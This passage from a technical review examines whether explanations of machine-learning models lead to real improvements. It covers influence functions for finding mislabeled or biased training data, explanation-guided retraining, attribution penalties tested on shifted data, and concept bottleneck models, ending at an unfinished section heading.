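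The Hessian can also be too large to compute in full. ResNet18, a small image classifier by current standards, has 11 million fitted numbers, so its Hessian would have about 121 trillion entries. Researchers therefore approximate it, for example by using only the network's last layer or a random sample of the training data. *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (Koh, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) found that random samples give inconsistent estimates. With more representative examples, 900 were enough to match the best result from random sampling, which used 1,300.

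Koh and Liang tested their estimates on a neural network that had not finished training, and the correlation with the true changes was 0.86. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they continued training from the existing θ after removing each example, which made the network less likely to end up in a different valley. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), a review of the field, describes later work that found discrepancies between the estimates and real retraining. The scores may instead roughly track the effect of forgetting an example while keeping the predictions for the other examples as they were. That could be useful to know, but it differs from the effect of deleting the example and training again.

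### Finding wrong labels

The usual procedure for cleaning a dataset is:

1. Train the model, and rank the training examples by their influence on its errors.
2. Have a person inspect the examples at the top of the list.
3. Correct the wrong labels, and remove examples that nobody can label.
4. Train the model again.
5. Compare it on fresh data with the old model, and with a model whose data someone cleaned by checking the same number of examples in a different order.

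The last comparison matters because inspecting training data usually helps a little, whatever the order.

Koh and Liang tested a way to find mislabeled training emails for a spam filter. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails, then had a program simulate an inspector, correcting every flipped label it came to. They had no trusted test set, so they ranked each email by its influence on itself, which approximates how much worse the model would do on that email if trained without it. Over 40 repeats, going through the emails in this order repaired the dataset with fewer checks than a random order or an order by training loss.

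Checking emails in random order is a weak baseline, since someone who checks a fifth of them finds about a fifth of the errors. Ranking by loss is a stronger one, because it takes almost no extra computation and a wrong label tends to be hard to fit. It also has a lot in common with ranking by influence. In the example of the mean, the size of a value's influence on itself is its squared distance from the prediction, and its loss is half of that, so the two rankings are identical. They differ in larger models because of the inverse Hessian, which gives more weight to an example whose features few others share, such as an email full of rare words. Koh and Liang plot the advantage of influence over loss but don't state its size, so it is hard to say whether it would justify the extra computation for a large model.

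Neither ranking is good at finding a wrong label that the network has memorised, because the loss on such an example is close to zero and the training gradient in the formula usually is too. This is a risk with large networks, which can memorise almost an entire dataset of shuffled labels.

Random mistakes are probably easier to find than the ones annotators make, since people tend to repeat the same error. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, imitated a biased annotator. They kept only the 4s and 9s from a standard set of handwritten digits and relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s. They then trained a small network on these images and picked a test image that it got wrong. The ten training images scored as most harmful for that error all had wrong labels. When they averaged the scores over all the network's errors, one cut-off caught almost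 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.40% of the right ones. A person who inspected the roughly 1,100 images above that cut-off would find more than 1,000 mistakes.

They then tried chest X-rays, marking 20% of the patients who had fluid around their lungs as healthy. For one misclassified scan, three of the ten most harmful training images had wrong labels. Jørgensen and colleagues compare this with a rate of 20%, but they had changed only the positive labels, so the rate in the whole training set should be nearer 10%. Ten images drawn at random would include at least three wrong labels about 7% of the time if the rate were 10%, and about a third of the time if it were 20%. One scan isn't enough to show whether harmful images are more likely to be mislabelled. Across the dataset, wrong labels did tend to score higher, but their scores overlapped much more with those of the right labels than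 they had for digits.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that part of the decline came from calculating the Hessian from only the last layer of ResNet18. They did not correct the labels and retrain. They also did not try ranking by loss or by the model's confidence, so the study shows that influence can detect biased labels but not that it is the best way.

The method also requires correct test labels. Suppose the same annotator had labelled the test digits and marked some 9s as 4s. A model that recognised one of those 9s would seem to have made an error, and the method would trace that error to correctly labelled 9s in the training data. Inspecting those images would waste time, and removing them automatically would strengthen the bias.

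### Biased human feedback

Companies that build chat models often train a second model, called a reward model, to score the replies. It learns from pairs of replies in which an annotator has marked the better one. If the annotators favour long or flattering replies, the reward model will give those replies higher scores, and the chat model will learn to produce them.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, looked for biased labels by choosing a test set to suit each suspected bias. To find annotators' preference for length, they assembled 2,629 pairs in which the better reply was also concise. A training label that increases the reward model's loss on these pairs probably reflects a preference for length itself. To find a preference for flattery, they used 171 pairs in which the better reply was helpful and objective.

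The reward models, based on Llama-3-8B, were trained on 15,000 pairs of replies after 6.56% of the labels were flipped to favour longer replies, or 4.17% to favour flattering ones. The table gives the chance that each ranking placed a randomly chosen flipped label above a randomly chosen untouched one.

| | Length | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Distance from the test pairs, model confidence or uncertainty | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
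| Guessing | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The methods that need less computation were only slightly better than guessing here, perhaps because a reward model can predict with high confidence that longer replies are better when many of its training labels favor them. At the same rate of false alarms, influence also caught more of the flipped labels than two language models that Min and colleagues had judge the pairs directly. For length, its lead over GPT-4o was only 5.3%.

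Then they applied the method to the original dataset, with no planted errors, and had people review the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones:

| | Wrong | Right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspicious labels | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random labels | 13 | 69 | 18 |

An inspector who followed the ranking would find a wrong label in about one of every two pairs she checked, compared with about one in eight if she checked them in random order. She would still have to read each pair, because automatically flipping all 100 suspicious labels would correct 47 mistakes and create 38 new ones.

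This is the most convincing evidence that influence helps people clean real data, but they first had to suspect that annotators preferred longer replies. They could then also have listed the pairs in which the annotator chose a much longer reply, which would have taken almost no effort and was not among the baselines. The results also depended heavily on the choice of test pairs. Fifty were enough, but using pairs from a different dataset reduced the score for length from 0.80 to 0.62.

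Min and colleagues also retrained the reward model after flipping the labels they had identified as harmful using influence estimates. They report that accuracy rose significantly on the concise and the less flattering pairs. However, they had used those same pairs to choose which labels to flip, so the result does not show an improvement on new data.

Computation is less of an obstacle than it was. In one study, compressing each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes made it possible to process 100,000 pairs in about 11 hours. Calculating the influence scores then took a minute and a half.

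### Removing examples that are not wrong

An example can have a correct label and still make a model worse. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, studied robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations. Every demonstration succeeds at the task, so there are no labels to correct, but some demonstrations are clumsy, and others teach a strategy that fails when conditions change. Their method works like this:

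1. Train the robot on all the demonstrations.
2. Have it attempt the task, 100 times in simulation or 25 times in reality, and record each success or failure.
3. For every action it took, use influence functions to estimate how much each demonstration made that action more likely.
4. Add up these scores for each demonstration, counting them as positive in successful attempts and negative in failures.
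5. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest totals, and train again.

The most interesting test involved a spurious correlation. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf, either horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. In the demonstrations, most horizontal pulls took place in front of a white background. The robot learned this association, so in front of a white background it often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, and knocked that book down. Its success rate rose from 44% to 84% after Agia and colleagues removed half the demonstrations according to their scores. Each figure comes from only 25 attempts, but a 40-point gap is unlikely to be luck.

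A rival method compared what the robot saw in successful and failed attempts. It identified the book on top as the cause of failure, because that book was there whenever the robot failed. Two other methods, which selected smooth and consistent demonstrations, kept too many of the horizontal pulls and barely helped. On another task, the robot had learned to slide a recycling bin under a shelf, but this failed every time after the researchers shifted the bin's weight. Removing demonstrations based on their influence brought back the alternative of picking the bin up, and the success rate rose from zero to between 84% and 88%.

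The paper's best-known result is that a robot can reach state-of-the-art performance with less than 33% of the data. Orgad and colleagues cite it as an example of interpretability leading to action. The result comes from one simulated task, in which two robot arms work together, and from a ranking that combined influence with a separate score for the quality of the demonstrations. On that task, training on fewer than 100 of the 300 demonstrations produced a better robot than the published one, which was trained on all of them. On a simple lifting task, about 15% of the data was enough, but on a third task removing almost any demonstration made performance worse. A team can't know in advance which kind of task it has, and the method doesn't determine how many demonstrations to remove.

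The book-pulling robot improved without anyone having to understand anything about backgrounds. People set up the shelf and recorded whether each attempt succeeded, and a program removed the low-scoring demonstrations. Human judgement of the data might even have hurt, since one rival method selected demonstrations that people had rated more highly, and the resulting robots were no better and sometimes worse. Orgad and colleagues define an action as a decision that a human makes in response to an insight and would not have made otherwise. Automatic removal hardly fits that definition. It shows that the scores contain useful information about the model, but not that an explanation helped somebody improve it.

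Removing data can also greatly shrink the training set. To break the link between the tag and arthritis in the invented hospital without any new X-rays, the engineers would have to discard 400 tagged arthritic images and 400 untagged healthy ones. That would leave 200 of the 1,000 images, 50 of each of the four kinds. They could instead collect 800 more, and a model trained on the resulting 1,800 X-rays would probably be much better at judging bone than one trained on 200.

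### Deciding what to collect

Koh and Liang give an example in which removing training data would make no sense. They trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang then deleted 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had returned. A model trained on the remaining data misclassified many of the children in the test set.

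The influence of each training patient on the model's predictions made the cause obvious. For a randomly chosen child that the model got wrong, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient, and three of them made the prediction worse while one made it better. The model's weights were less revealing, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child.

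An engineer who removed the harmful examples would have only one child left in the training data. All four records are accurate, but there are too few of them. She has to read the list and infer that she should look for more children, and nobody had to make such an inference in the robot experiments. Koh and Liang stopped at the diagnosis, so they did not show that the explanation led to a better model. A table of the model's error rates and patient numbers by age group would also have revealed the problem, if somebody had thought to check age.

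Most other work on selecting new data starts with examples already collected. Agia and colleagues held back some of their demonstrations and used influence to choose which ones to add. Yang, Pani and Zhang (2025), in *How to Achieve Higher Accuracy with Less Training Points?*, used a similar method to choose training reviews for a simple model that judges whether film reviews are positive. Their paper is a course project and has not been peer reviewed. The model initially classified 61.4% of the test reviews correctly. Adding 2,768 more training reviews raised this to 62.7%, and adding only the most useful tenth of them raised it to 63.0%. The best of the six selection rules they tried added 60% of the new reviews and reached 64.4%. These differences are small, and choosing the best of six rules by its test score exaggerates the gain. Both methods need the finished demonstration or the labelled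 review before they can calculate its influence, so they may save training time but not the cost of collecting the data.

To save that cost, a method has to estimate an example's influence before anyone has labelled it. Yao, Dumitrascu and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization*, do this in a loop:

1. Choose a goal, written G, such as a low loss on a particular set of unlabelled images.
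2. Train the model on the labelled data, and train several other networks on different subsets of the same data.
3. For each unlabelled candidate x, use the other networks to guess its label, and estimate how much adding x would improve G.
4. Have a person label the candidate with the highest estimate, add it to the data, and repeat.

The estimate in step 3 is

score(x) = ∇G(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇E[L(x, y)]

where E[L(x, y)] is the model's average loss on x over the labels y that x might have. This is Koh and Liang's formula with the goal in place of the test loss and with the sign reversed, so that a high score now means a useful example. For a broad family of models, Yao and colleagues show that the score is the product of two quantities. One is how far an update based on x would move the model towards the goal, and the other is how far the model's prediction for x is from the truth. If the model is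 already right about x, the score is zero however unusual x may be.

The standard alternative is to label the examples the model is least certain about. However, uncertainty is difficult to measure in neural networks, and an uncertain example may be irrelevant to the goal. Yao and colleagues report that their method needed substantially fewer labels than uncertainty-based methods to reach the same performance on image and text classification. People chose the goal and supplied the labels, but didn't have to interpret the scores.

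The method can miss useful images when the networks that guess the labels make the same mistakes as the main model. Suppose the goal is a low loss on unlabelled X-rays from the second hospital, which have no tags. The networks were trained on the same 1,000 X-rays as the main model, so they probably rely on the tag too. They would all label an untagged arthritic knee "healthy", and so would the main model. The estimated gap between prediction and truth would be close to zero, so the method would pass over the image even though the model needs it. Choosing X-rays from the second hospital at random would work better.

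Influence could also help people label future data better. Min and colleagues simulated an expert, Alice, who labelled 432 pairs of replies, and a less skilled annotator, Bob, who labelled 8,218. Each judged replies by a weighted sum of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but Bob used the wrong weights. The researchers calculated which of Bob's labels helped or harmed a reward model tested on Alice's pairs, then adjusted his weights to separate the helpful labels from the harmful ones. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, and the reward model's accuracy by 2.2%. Adjustments based on distance instead of influence lowered both.

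Bob, though, is a formula that a program updated using thousands of scores at once. A human annotator would more likely look at a few dozen of her most harmful labels and try to work out what they had in common. People found this difficult when they looked at groups of misclassified images. Agia and colleagues leave a similar step to future work, in which someone would study the most useful demonstrations and tell the people who record new ones what to do differently.

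## Correcting a model by correcting its explanations

Choosing training data is an indirect way to use an explanation. A more direct way is to correct the explanation itself. Someone looks at the saliency map, marks the hospital tag as irrelevant, and trains the model again so that the tag counts for less. Researchers have built many versions of this loop, but the steps are much the same:

1. The model gives an answer, and an explanation method shows which words or regions it relied on.
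2. A person marks the ones that should not count, or adds ones that should.
3. A program uses the marks to change the model, usually by retraining it.

Each mark should help more than a corrected label because it identifies the model's fault. If the model classifies a healthy knee as arthritic because of its tag, correcting the label only adds one more healthy knee to the data. The model could adjust by relying on the bone, the darkness of the film or some quirk of that one image. A mark on the tag shows that the tag caused the error.

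### How a correction enters the model

The bluntest method is to delete the features a model should not rely on. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) describes an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues did this using LIME on messages from online discussion groups. The messages contain many spurious signals. For instance, some punctuation marks are more common in one group because a few people who wrote there used them habitually. Crowd workers looked at LIME's explanations of ten predictions and picked out words that should not have scored highly. The researchers deleted those words from the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the process. The classifier generalised better after each of the three rounds.

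Deleting words is harder to apply to a neural network, which builds its own features out of many words. FIND, a system that Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues published in 2020, shows people a word cloud for each feature that a small text network has learned. If people judge a feature irrelevant, FIND switches it off and retrains the network on the rest. FIND worked better on gender bias in an abusive-language detector than on a sentiment classifier trained on reviews of one type of product and tested on another. The survey's explanation is that an overview of the whole model makes large faults visible but hides subtle ones.

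A second approach keeps the feature but breaks its link with the label. In CAIPI, which Teso and Kersting introduced in 2019, a person marks the irrelevant part of an example, and a program adds copies with that part changed and the label kept the same. For the invented hospital, the program could erase the tag from copies of 400 arthritic images and paste it onto copies of 400 healthy ones. The data would then contain 450 arthritic and 450 healthy images with the tag, and the same numbers without it, the same balance as if the hospital had collected 800 new X-rays.

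Doing both matters because if the program only erased tags, 450 of the 500 tagged images would still show arthritic knees, and the tag would predict arthritis as well as before. The copies still show the same bones on the same film, so if the tagged images are slightly darker, darkness still predicts arthritis. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites earlier findings that training on edited copies can be ineffective or harmful. In CAIPI's own test on text, a program answered in place of a person and treated 20% of the words as relevant.

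The third approach leaves the data alone and changes what training rewards. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty for relying on marked features. For one training example x, the loss is

loss = −log p(correct label) + λ · Σⱼ (mⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ)² + β · Σᵢ θᵢ²

- The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier. It is 0.69 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 50%, and 0.02 if it gives it 98%.
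- In the second term, mⱼ is 1 if someone has marked feature j as irrelevant and 0 if not, and ∂f/∂xⱼ is the gradient of the output f for that feature. Unmarked features cost nothing. The number λ sets how much the model must pay for being sensitive to the marked ones.
- The third term adds up the squares of the model's fitted numbers θ, multiplied by a small number β. It is a standard penalty that discourages large weights and so makes the output change more smoothly.

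Suppose a model's output is 3 × tag + 1 × bone, and someone has marked the tag. The gradient for the tag is 3, so the penalty is 9λ. Reducing the tag's weight to 1 cuts the penalty to λ, and training will do this if the loss in accuracy on the training data costs less than 8λ. (This ignores the small penalty on large weights.)

### What happened when people made the corrections

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, gave 77 people with little or no programming experience half an hour to improve a program that sorts messages into "hockey" and "baseball" folders. The program started with ten labelled messages, and another 1,185 unlabelled ones were available. It used naive Bayes, a simple classifier that uses word counts to estimate how likely each word is to appear in each folder.

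Forty people used a version called EluciDebug, which showed the words behind each prediction and a bar chart of every word in the model. They could label messages, add or remove words, and drag a word's bar higher, which adds imaginary occurrences of the word to that folder's count. The other 37 people saw no explanations and could only label messages. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores, which combine the share of the program's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

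| | Explanations, words and labels | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with a short list of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

In the first F1 row, which covers the classifiers people worked with during the study, the explanations group scored higher. But the labels-only classifiers could use only ten words at a time, while the people with EluciDebug had built up lists of about 36. When Kulesza and colleagues later rebuilt all the classifiers with every available word, the labels-only group, whose members had labelled almost four times as many messages, scored 0.07 higher.

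Each action with EluciDebug raised F1 by 0.34 points out of 100 on average, compared with 0.16 for a label, and the labels-only group was never ahead after equal numbers of actions. Correcting words therefore looks most useful when there are few examples to label or when labelling each one is expensive.

People who had used EluciDebug also scored 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how the classifier worked, compared with 10.4 for the others. The EluciDebug users could see a chart of important words during the test, which may explain some of the difference. The larger problem is that the other group had neither explanations nor the richer way to give feedback, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

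Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, separated the two. They also used hockey and baseball emails and naive Bayes, but half of their participants saw the three most influential words highlighted in each email and half did not. Within each half, a third of the people gave no feedback, a third corrected or confirmed labels, and a third named the three words that they thought should matter. Everyone reviewed 20 emails. There were two experiments with 180 people each, one with a weak classifier and one with a strong classifier. Afterwards the researchers applied each person's feedback and measured accuracy on test emails:

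| | Before feedback | After labels | After words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak classifier (trained on 16 emails) | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Strong classifier (trained on 200 emails) | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

Seeing an explanation changed each of these gains by less than 0.2 percentage points. The improvement came from the extra supervision. Twenty new labels more than doubled the weak classifier's training data, and people who named words contributed knowledge about sport that they already had.

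This is the clearest evidence against the loop, but the task was well suited to working without explanations, because anyone who knows the sports can name useful words without looking inside the model. An explanation can help more when the aim is to remove a shortcut, such as a model's reliance on the hospital tag in a knee X-ray, which nobody would mention if asked to name the important parts of the image. The classifier also stayed the same while people worked, so they could not use the effect of one correction to adjust the next, as EluciDebug's users could.

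A team can check for this problem by having a second group mark the same examples in the same way without seeing the explanations, then retraining the model separately on those marks. If the two retrained models do equally well, the marks were useful without the explanations.

When the classifier was weak, the explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while the chance to give feedback had the opposite effect. People were poor at predicting whether the model would improve. Of those who had given the weak classifier no feedback, 53% thought it would now correctly label an email it had just got wrong.

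Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found only 15 studies up to 2021 that used explanations to collect corrections for language models and then applied those corrections. All 15 used English text, most dealt with simple classification, and four simulated the feedback. Only two tested pre-trained language models such as BERT. Most of the 15 compared a model before and after correction, or compared versions of one system, so they could not show whether the same effort without explanations would have improved the model as much. No study had compared ways of entering corrections to find out which suits which task.

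The survey also repeats a criticism that the faults in such studies are often too easy to fix. An engineer could remove many of them by stripping out punctuation and names before training, without consulting anyone. Corrections tend to bring only small gains when a model is already fairly good, as with the strong email classifier. The survey reports no wide deployment of the approach.

### A clean map with the same shortcut

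A penalty on an explanation gives training a reason to improve the explanation, which it can sometimes do without changing what the model relies on. For the loss of Ross and colleagues, a single feature is enough to show this. Let t be the brightness of the hospital tag, from 0 (no tag) to 1 (a normal tag), and suppose the tag's contribution to the "arthritic" score is

10 × (3t² − 2t³)

This is 0 without a tag and 10 with one, so the tag has a large effect. But the gradient is 60t(1 − t), which is zero at t = 0 and t = 1. Every training image has either no tag or a normal one, so the penalty is zero on all of them, and a gradient map would be dark where the tag is. The output changes at the brightnesses in between, which never occur in the data.

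Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this weakness by penalising the largest gradient found near the training example when only the marked features vary. In the tag example, a search that reached t = 0.5 would find a gradient of 15. Finding the true maximum is infeasible for a large network, so they approximate it, for instance by trying random changes. They also argue that the original loss needs a heavy penalty on large weights to work well, and that this penalty makes it harder for the model to learn from the features that should count. They report 20% fewer test errors than earlier methods across datasets with shortcuts. They also report that marking a fifth of the training examples can be enough to mitigate a shortcut effectively.

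Another escape route exists in classifiers with several classes. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove that a common type of heatmap can change completely while every prediction stays the same. The classifier computes a score for each class, and only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. Adding the same amount to every class's score in one region therefore changes all the maps and none of the answers. In this invented example, a network chooses between two breeds of dog, and the heatmaps divide each score between the dog and the background:

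| | Dog | Background | Total score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle, before correction | 1 | 4 | 5 | 98% |
| Corgi, before correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2% |
| Beagle, after correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 98% |
| Corgi, after correction | 1 | −4 | −3 | 2% |

After the false repair, the background still accounts for the whole difference between the breeds, even though it contributes nothing in the beagle map. An engineer who looked only at that map would think the repair had worked. Setpal and Liu avoid this mistake by subtracting one class's map from the other's. The beagle map minus the corgi map is 0 for the dog and 4 for the background, both before and after the false repair.

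They then build the subtracted maps into the loss. With two classes, ordinary cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(−object − background)), where "object" and "background" are the subtracted contributions of each region. Here it is about 0.02, which leaves almost nothing for training to correct. The new loss counts the background against the correct class whether its contribution is positive or negative, giving log(1 + exp(−object + |background|)), or about 4.02. Training can reduce this loss only by making the dog matter more or the background matter less.

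There is also experimental evidence that a model's explanations can improve without its behaviour improving. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) describes two extra losses designed to improve the structure of the "reasons" that a method finds inside a small image classifier. The loss that improved this structure more did not raise accuracy (99.05%, compared with 99.11% for ordinary training) or add protection against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input meant to cause an error. The other loss gave some protection. These losses do not penalise marked regions, so the result is only indirect evidence about the method of Ross and colleagues.

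A model can also keep using the shortcut through a feature that nobody marked. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) reports that spurious information can persist after a penalty and that models can still exploit it, especially when the shortcut is correlated with other input features. The hospital tag, for example, may be correlated with darker film.

The map that training has just optimised would show none of these failures. A counterfactual test can reveal them, provided the engineer varies the film's brightness as well as the tag.

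### When people mark the wrong things

Corrections can also make a model worse because the person making them is mistaken. Smith-Renner and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Ahn and colleagues of a personalised news service that let readers view and edit the profile of their interests. Readers liked having control, but their edits could harm the system's performance. More recent work in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey suggests this happens because people concentrate on the few features that differ most from what they expected and ignore the rest, and because lay people are poor at judging how much weight a feature should have. Corrections that each fix one prediction can also together make the model worse overall.

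Relying on a person's expectations is especially risky when a surprising feature really matters, as asthma did in the pneumonia model. Before accepting a mark, the team should ask whether changing that feature alone could change the correct answer. Changing a hospital tag could not, but changing whether a patient has asthma could, so penalising the asthma column would be the wrong repair.

Marking parts of an input does not work for every fault. Blur or a scanner's brightness affects the whole image, and masking the whole image would train the model to ignore the knee too. In tasks that compare two sentences, the fault may lie in how the sentences relate, so marking single words may not help.

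Harmful marks usually lower accuracy on a separate set of labelled examples, provided that set includes cases where the shortcut fails. EluciDebug has an undo button because its designers knew of earlier studies in which users had made predictions worse. Having several people mark the same examples also helps, because disagreement reveals doubtful marks, although the people may all share the same misconception. Ghitu and colleagues found that the quality of the marks mattered more than the quantity, which suggests it is better to have two people check 500 images than to have one person mark 1,000.

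### Do attribution penalties work on shifted data?

The most important test uses shifted data, in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label as it did in training. Setpal and Liu compared seven ways of training the same type of image network. In the Waterbirds training set, every waterbird appears in front of water and every landbird in front of land, and the shifted test images swap the backgrounds. In the shifted images for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the backgrounds have been replaced. Spawrious contains generated pictures of dogs in unfamiliar settings, and the table shows results for its hardest version.

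| Accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, usual | Waterbirds, swapped | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, replaced | Spawrious, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.5 | 38.4 | 82.3 | 74.7 | 79.8 |
| ABN (learns which regions to attend to) | 97.4 | 51.9 | 79.9 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| GALS (guides the heatmap) | 97.4 | 63.2 | 82.4 | 75.2 | 84.1 |
| EBL (penalises background in the heatmap) | 96.3 | 51.5 | 82.7 | 75.8 | 79.4 |
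| Background masked in training images | 92.3 | 64.4 | 80.7 | 75.5 | 80.8 |
| CFA (uses masks on internal features) | 93.1 | 77.5 | 79.5 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| Penalty on subtracted maps | 94.4 | 79.1 | 81.3 | 76.8 | 88.7 |

The new penalty more than doubled accuracy on the swapped Waterbirds images and did best on every shifted test. The older explanation-based methods, ABN, GALS and EBL, were less reliable. All three helped on Waterbirds, but ABN did much worse than ordinary training on the other two tests, and EBL made no real difference on Spawrious. GALS and EBL did no better than ordinary training on the replaced ImageNet backgrounds when they used coarser heatmaps.

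Setpal and Liu suspect that the older methods struggle because their maps can change without the predictions changing. This problem does not arise for Waterbirds, where the network has a single output. But it can't be the whole explanation, because EBL reached 89.1% on a medium version of Spawrious, which has four breeds, compared with 73.4% for ordinary training.

The most informative baseline in the table is masking the backgrounds, which uses the same outlines of each bird or dog as the other methods but no explanation of the model. On the swapped Waterbirds images, masking gained 26 points over ordinary training, more than any of the three older explanation-based methods did. The new penalty gained another 15 points, so penalising the explanation can improve on what the outlines achieve alone. However, its lead over CFA on Waterbirds is within the variation between runs, and Setpal and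 Liu ran each method only three times.

The outlines in this experiment came with the dataset or from segmentation programs, and nobody looked at an explanation and corrected it. The only human judgement was that backgrounds should not count. If a real shift involved something other than backgrounds, such as younger birds with different feathers, the outlines might not help. The method is also designed for convolutional networks and does not carry over easily to transformers, the architecture behind most current large models.

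There is less evidence for newer architectures. *Saliency-R1* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about images and receives a reward in training when its saliency maps highlight the right regions. The model did better than its base model on noisy images and on medical questions unlike its training data. The base model didn't have the additional training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the saliency reward.

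Correcting a model's explanations often lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. The new penalty lowered accuracy by about four points on the usual Waterbirds images and one point on ImageNet. This is expected because a background that usually matches the bird helps identify it as long as the match holds. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) shows mathematically that, for simpler models, learning a spurious correlation can lower the error on data like the training set, but not on data where the correlation is gone.

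The trade-off can still be worthwhile. On Waterbirds, the penalty loses 4.1 points on usual images and gains 40.7 on swapped ones, so it reduces total errors if more than about 9% of the images have swapped backgrounds. On ImageNet, the threshold is about a third. A team therefore needs to report accuracy on both kinds of image, and preferably for each group as well. *Peel, Don't Whack* cites a 2021 result by Khani and Liang that removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others, a difference that an average over everyone would hide.

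## Editing the model's internal features

When a person marks the hospital tag as irrelevant, the model still has to learn to ignore it through training. Some explanations instead identify a part of the model, such as a unit that responds to bone spurs or a layer that seems to hold a fact. An engineer can then try to change that part directly, which may require no new data and sometimes no retraining. This works only if the explanation is right about what the part does, and if changing that part is a good way to change the model's behaviour.

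### Models built around named concepts

The surest way to get a part called "bone spur" is to build one in. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this for knee arthritis:

1. A network takes an X-ray and predicts ten ratings that radiologists use, such as how much the joint space has narrowed and how large the bone spurs are.
2. A smaller network predicts the arthritis grade from those ten ratings, with no access to the X-ray.
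3. A radiologist who disagrees with a rating replaces it, and the smaller network calculates the grade again.

In an invented example with two ratings, the grade is 0.2 + 0.6 × spurs + 0.7 × narrowing. The model rates the spurs at 2 and the narrowing at 1, which gives a grade of 2.1. The radiologist sees that the apparent spurs are a flaw in the image and changes their rating to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.9.

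Koh and colleagues used 36,369 X-rays with grades from 0 to 3. Without corrections, the error (the root of the average squared error) was between 0.42 and 0.44, about the same as for an ordinary network. Correcting two of the ten ratings reduced it to about 0.3. A program, rather than a radiologist, made the corrections by replacing the predicted ratings with ones already in the dataset, most of which came from a single radiologist. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe the corrections as the work of domain experts, which makes the experiment sound more realistic than it was. Koh and colleagues think a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but say that more careful studies with people are needed to show this.

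A correction also fixes only one patient's grade. The model's weights do not change, so it will make the same mistake on the next similar X-ray unless someone corrects that one too.

Corrections can even make the grade worse, depending on how the two networks learned. Koh and colleagues trained some models on a combined loss:

loss = error in the grade + λ × error in the ratings

When λ was only 0.01, replacing the predicted ratings with the true ones slightly increased the error in the grade. With so little weight on accurate ratings, the first network could use the output reserved for "bone spur" to pass on other useful information. The second network learned to rely on that information, so true ratings were unfamiliar inputs. Training the second network separately, on true ratings, avoided the problem. Models trained this way had the lowest error when the program corrected all ten ratings,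 but did slightly worse than the others when it corrected none.

A concept bottleneck can also make a model rely less on a shortcut, even when nobody corrects the model. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species had its own kind of background in training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. An ordinary network got 62.7% of the test images wrong, and the best concept bottleneck models got 48.2% wrong. Many species have black wings, so birds with black wings appeared on many backgrounds in training, and the background was not much help in predicting black wings. On ordinary bird photographs, the bottleneck models did worse, with error rates of 19.9% to 24.3%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

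The invented hospital would fare worse, because nearly all its tagged images show arthritic knees, and arthritic knees tend to have bone spurs. The tag therefore predicts spurs almost as well as it predicts arthritis, and the first network could use the tag to predict a spur. The network would score well on test images from the same hospital, and the radiologists would see a grade explained entirely in medical terms.

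Bottleneck models also need extra labels. Ten ratings for each of 36,369 X-rays add up to about 364,000. Koh and colleagues found that one type of bottleneck model needed only a quarter of the X-rays to match an ordinary network trained on all of them. But with ten ratings and a grade for each image, that quarter still takes about 100,000 labels, compared with about 36,000 grades for the ordinary network. Using fewer images but more labels is worthwhile where each image requires an expensive procedure and a doctor has to look at it anyway.

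Newer methods try to avoid the need for human concept labels. In *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) ask GPT-4 to list useful concepts for each class, then use CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, to estimate how well each concept fits an image. They report higher accuracy than comparable bottleneck models. But in one prompt they ask GPT-4 for the things most commonly seen around an object. For a duck, these would presumably include water, which the bird classifier in the study by Balayn and colleagues used to recognise mergansers. A bottleneck model built this way could include the shortcut as a named concept and still rely on it, though the name would make it easy to spot and delete.

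### Switching a feature off

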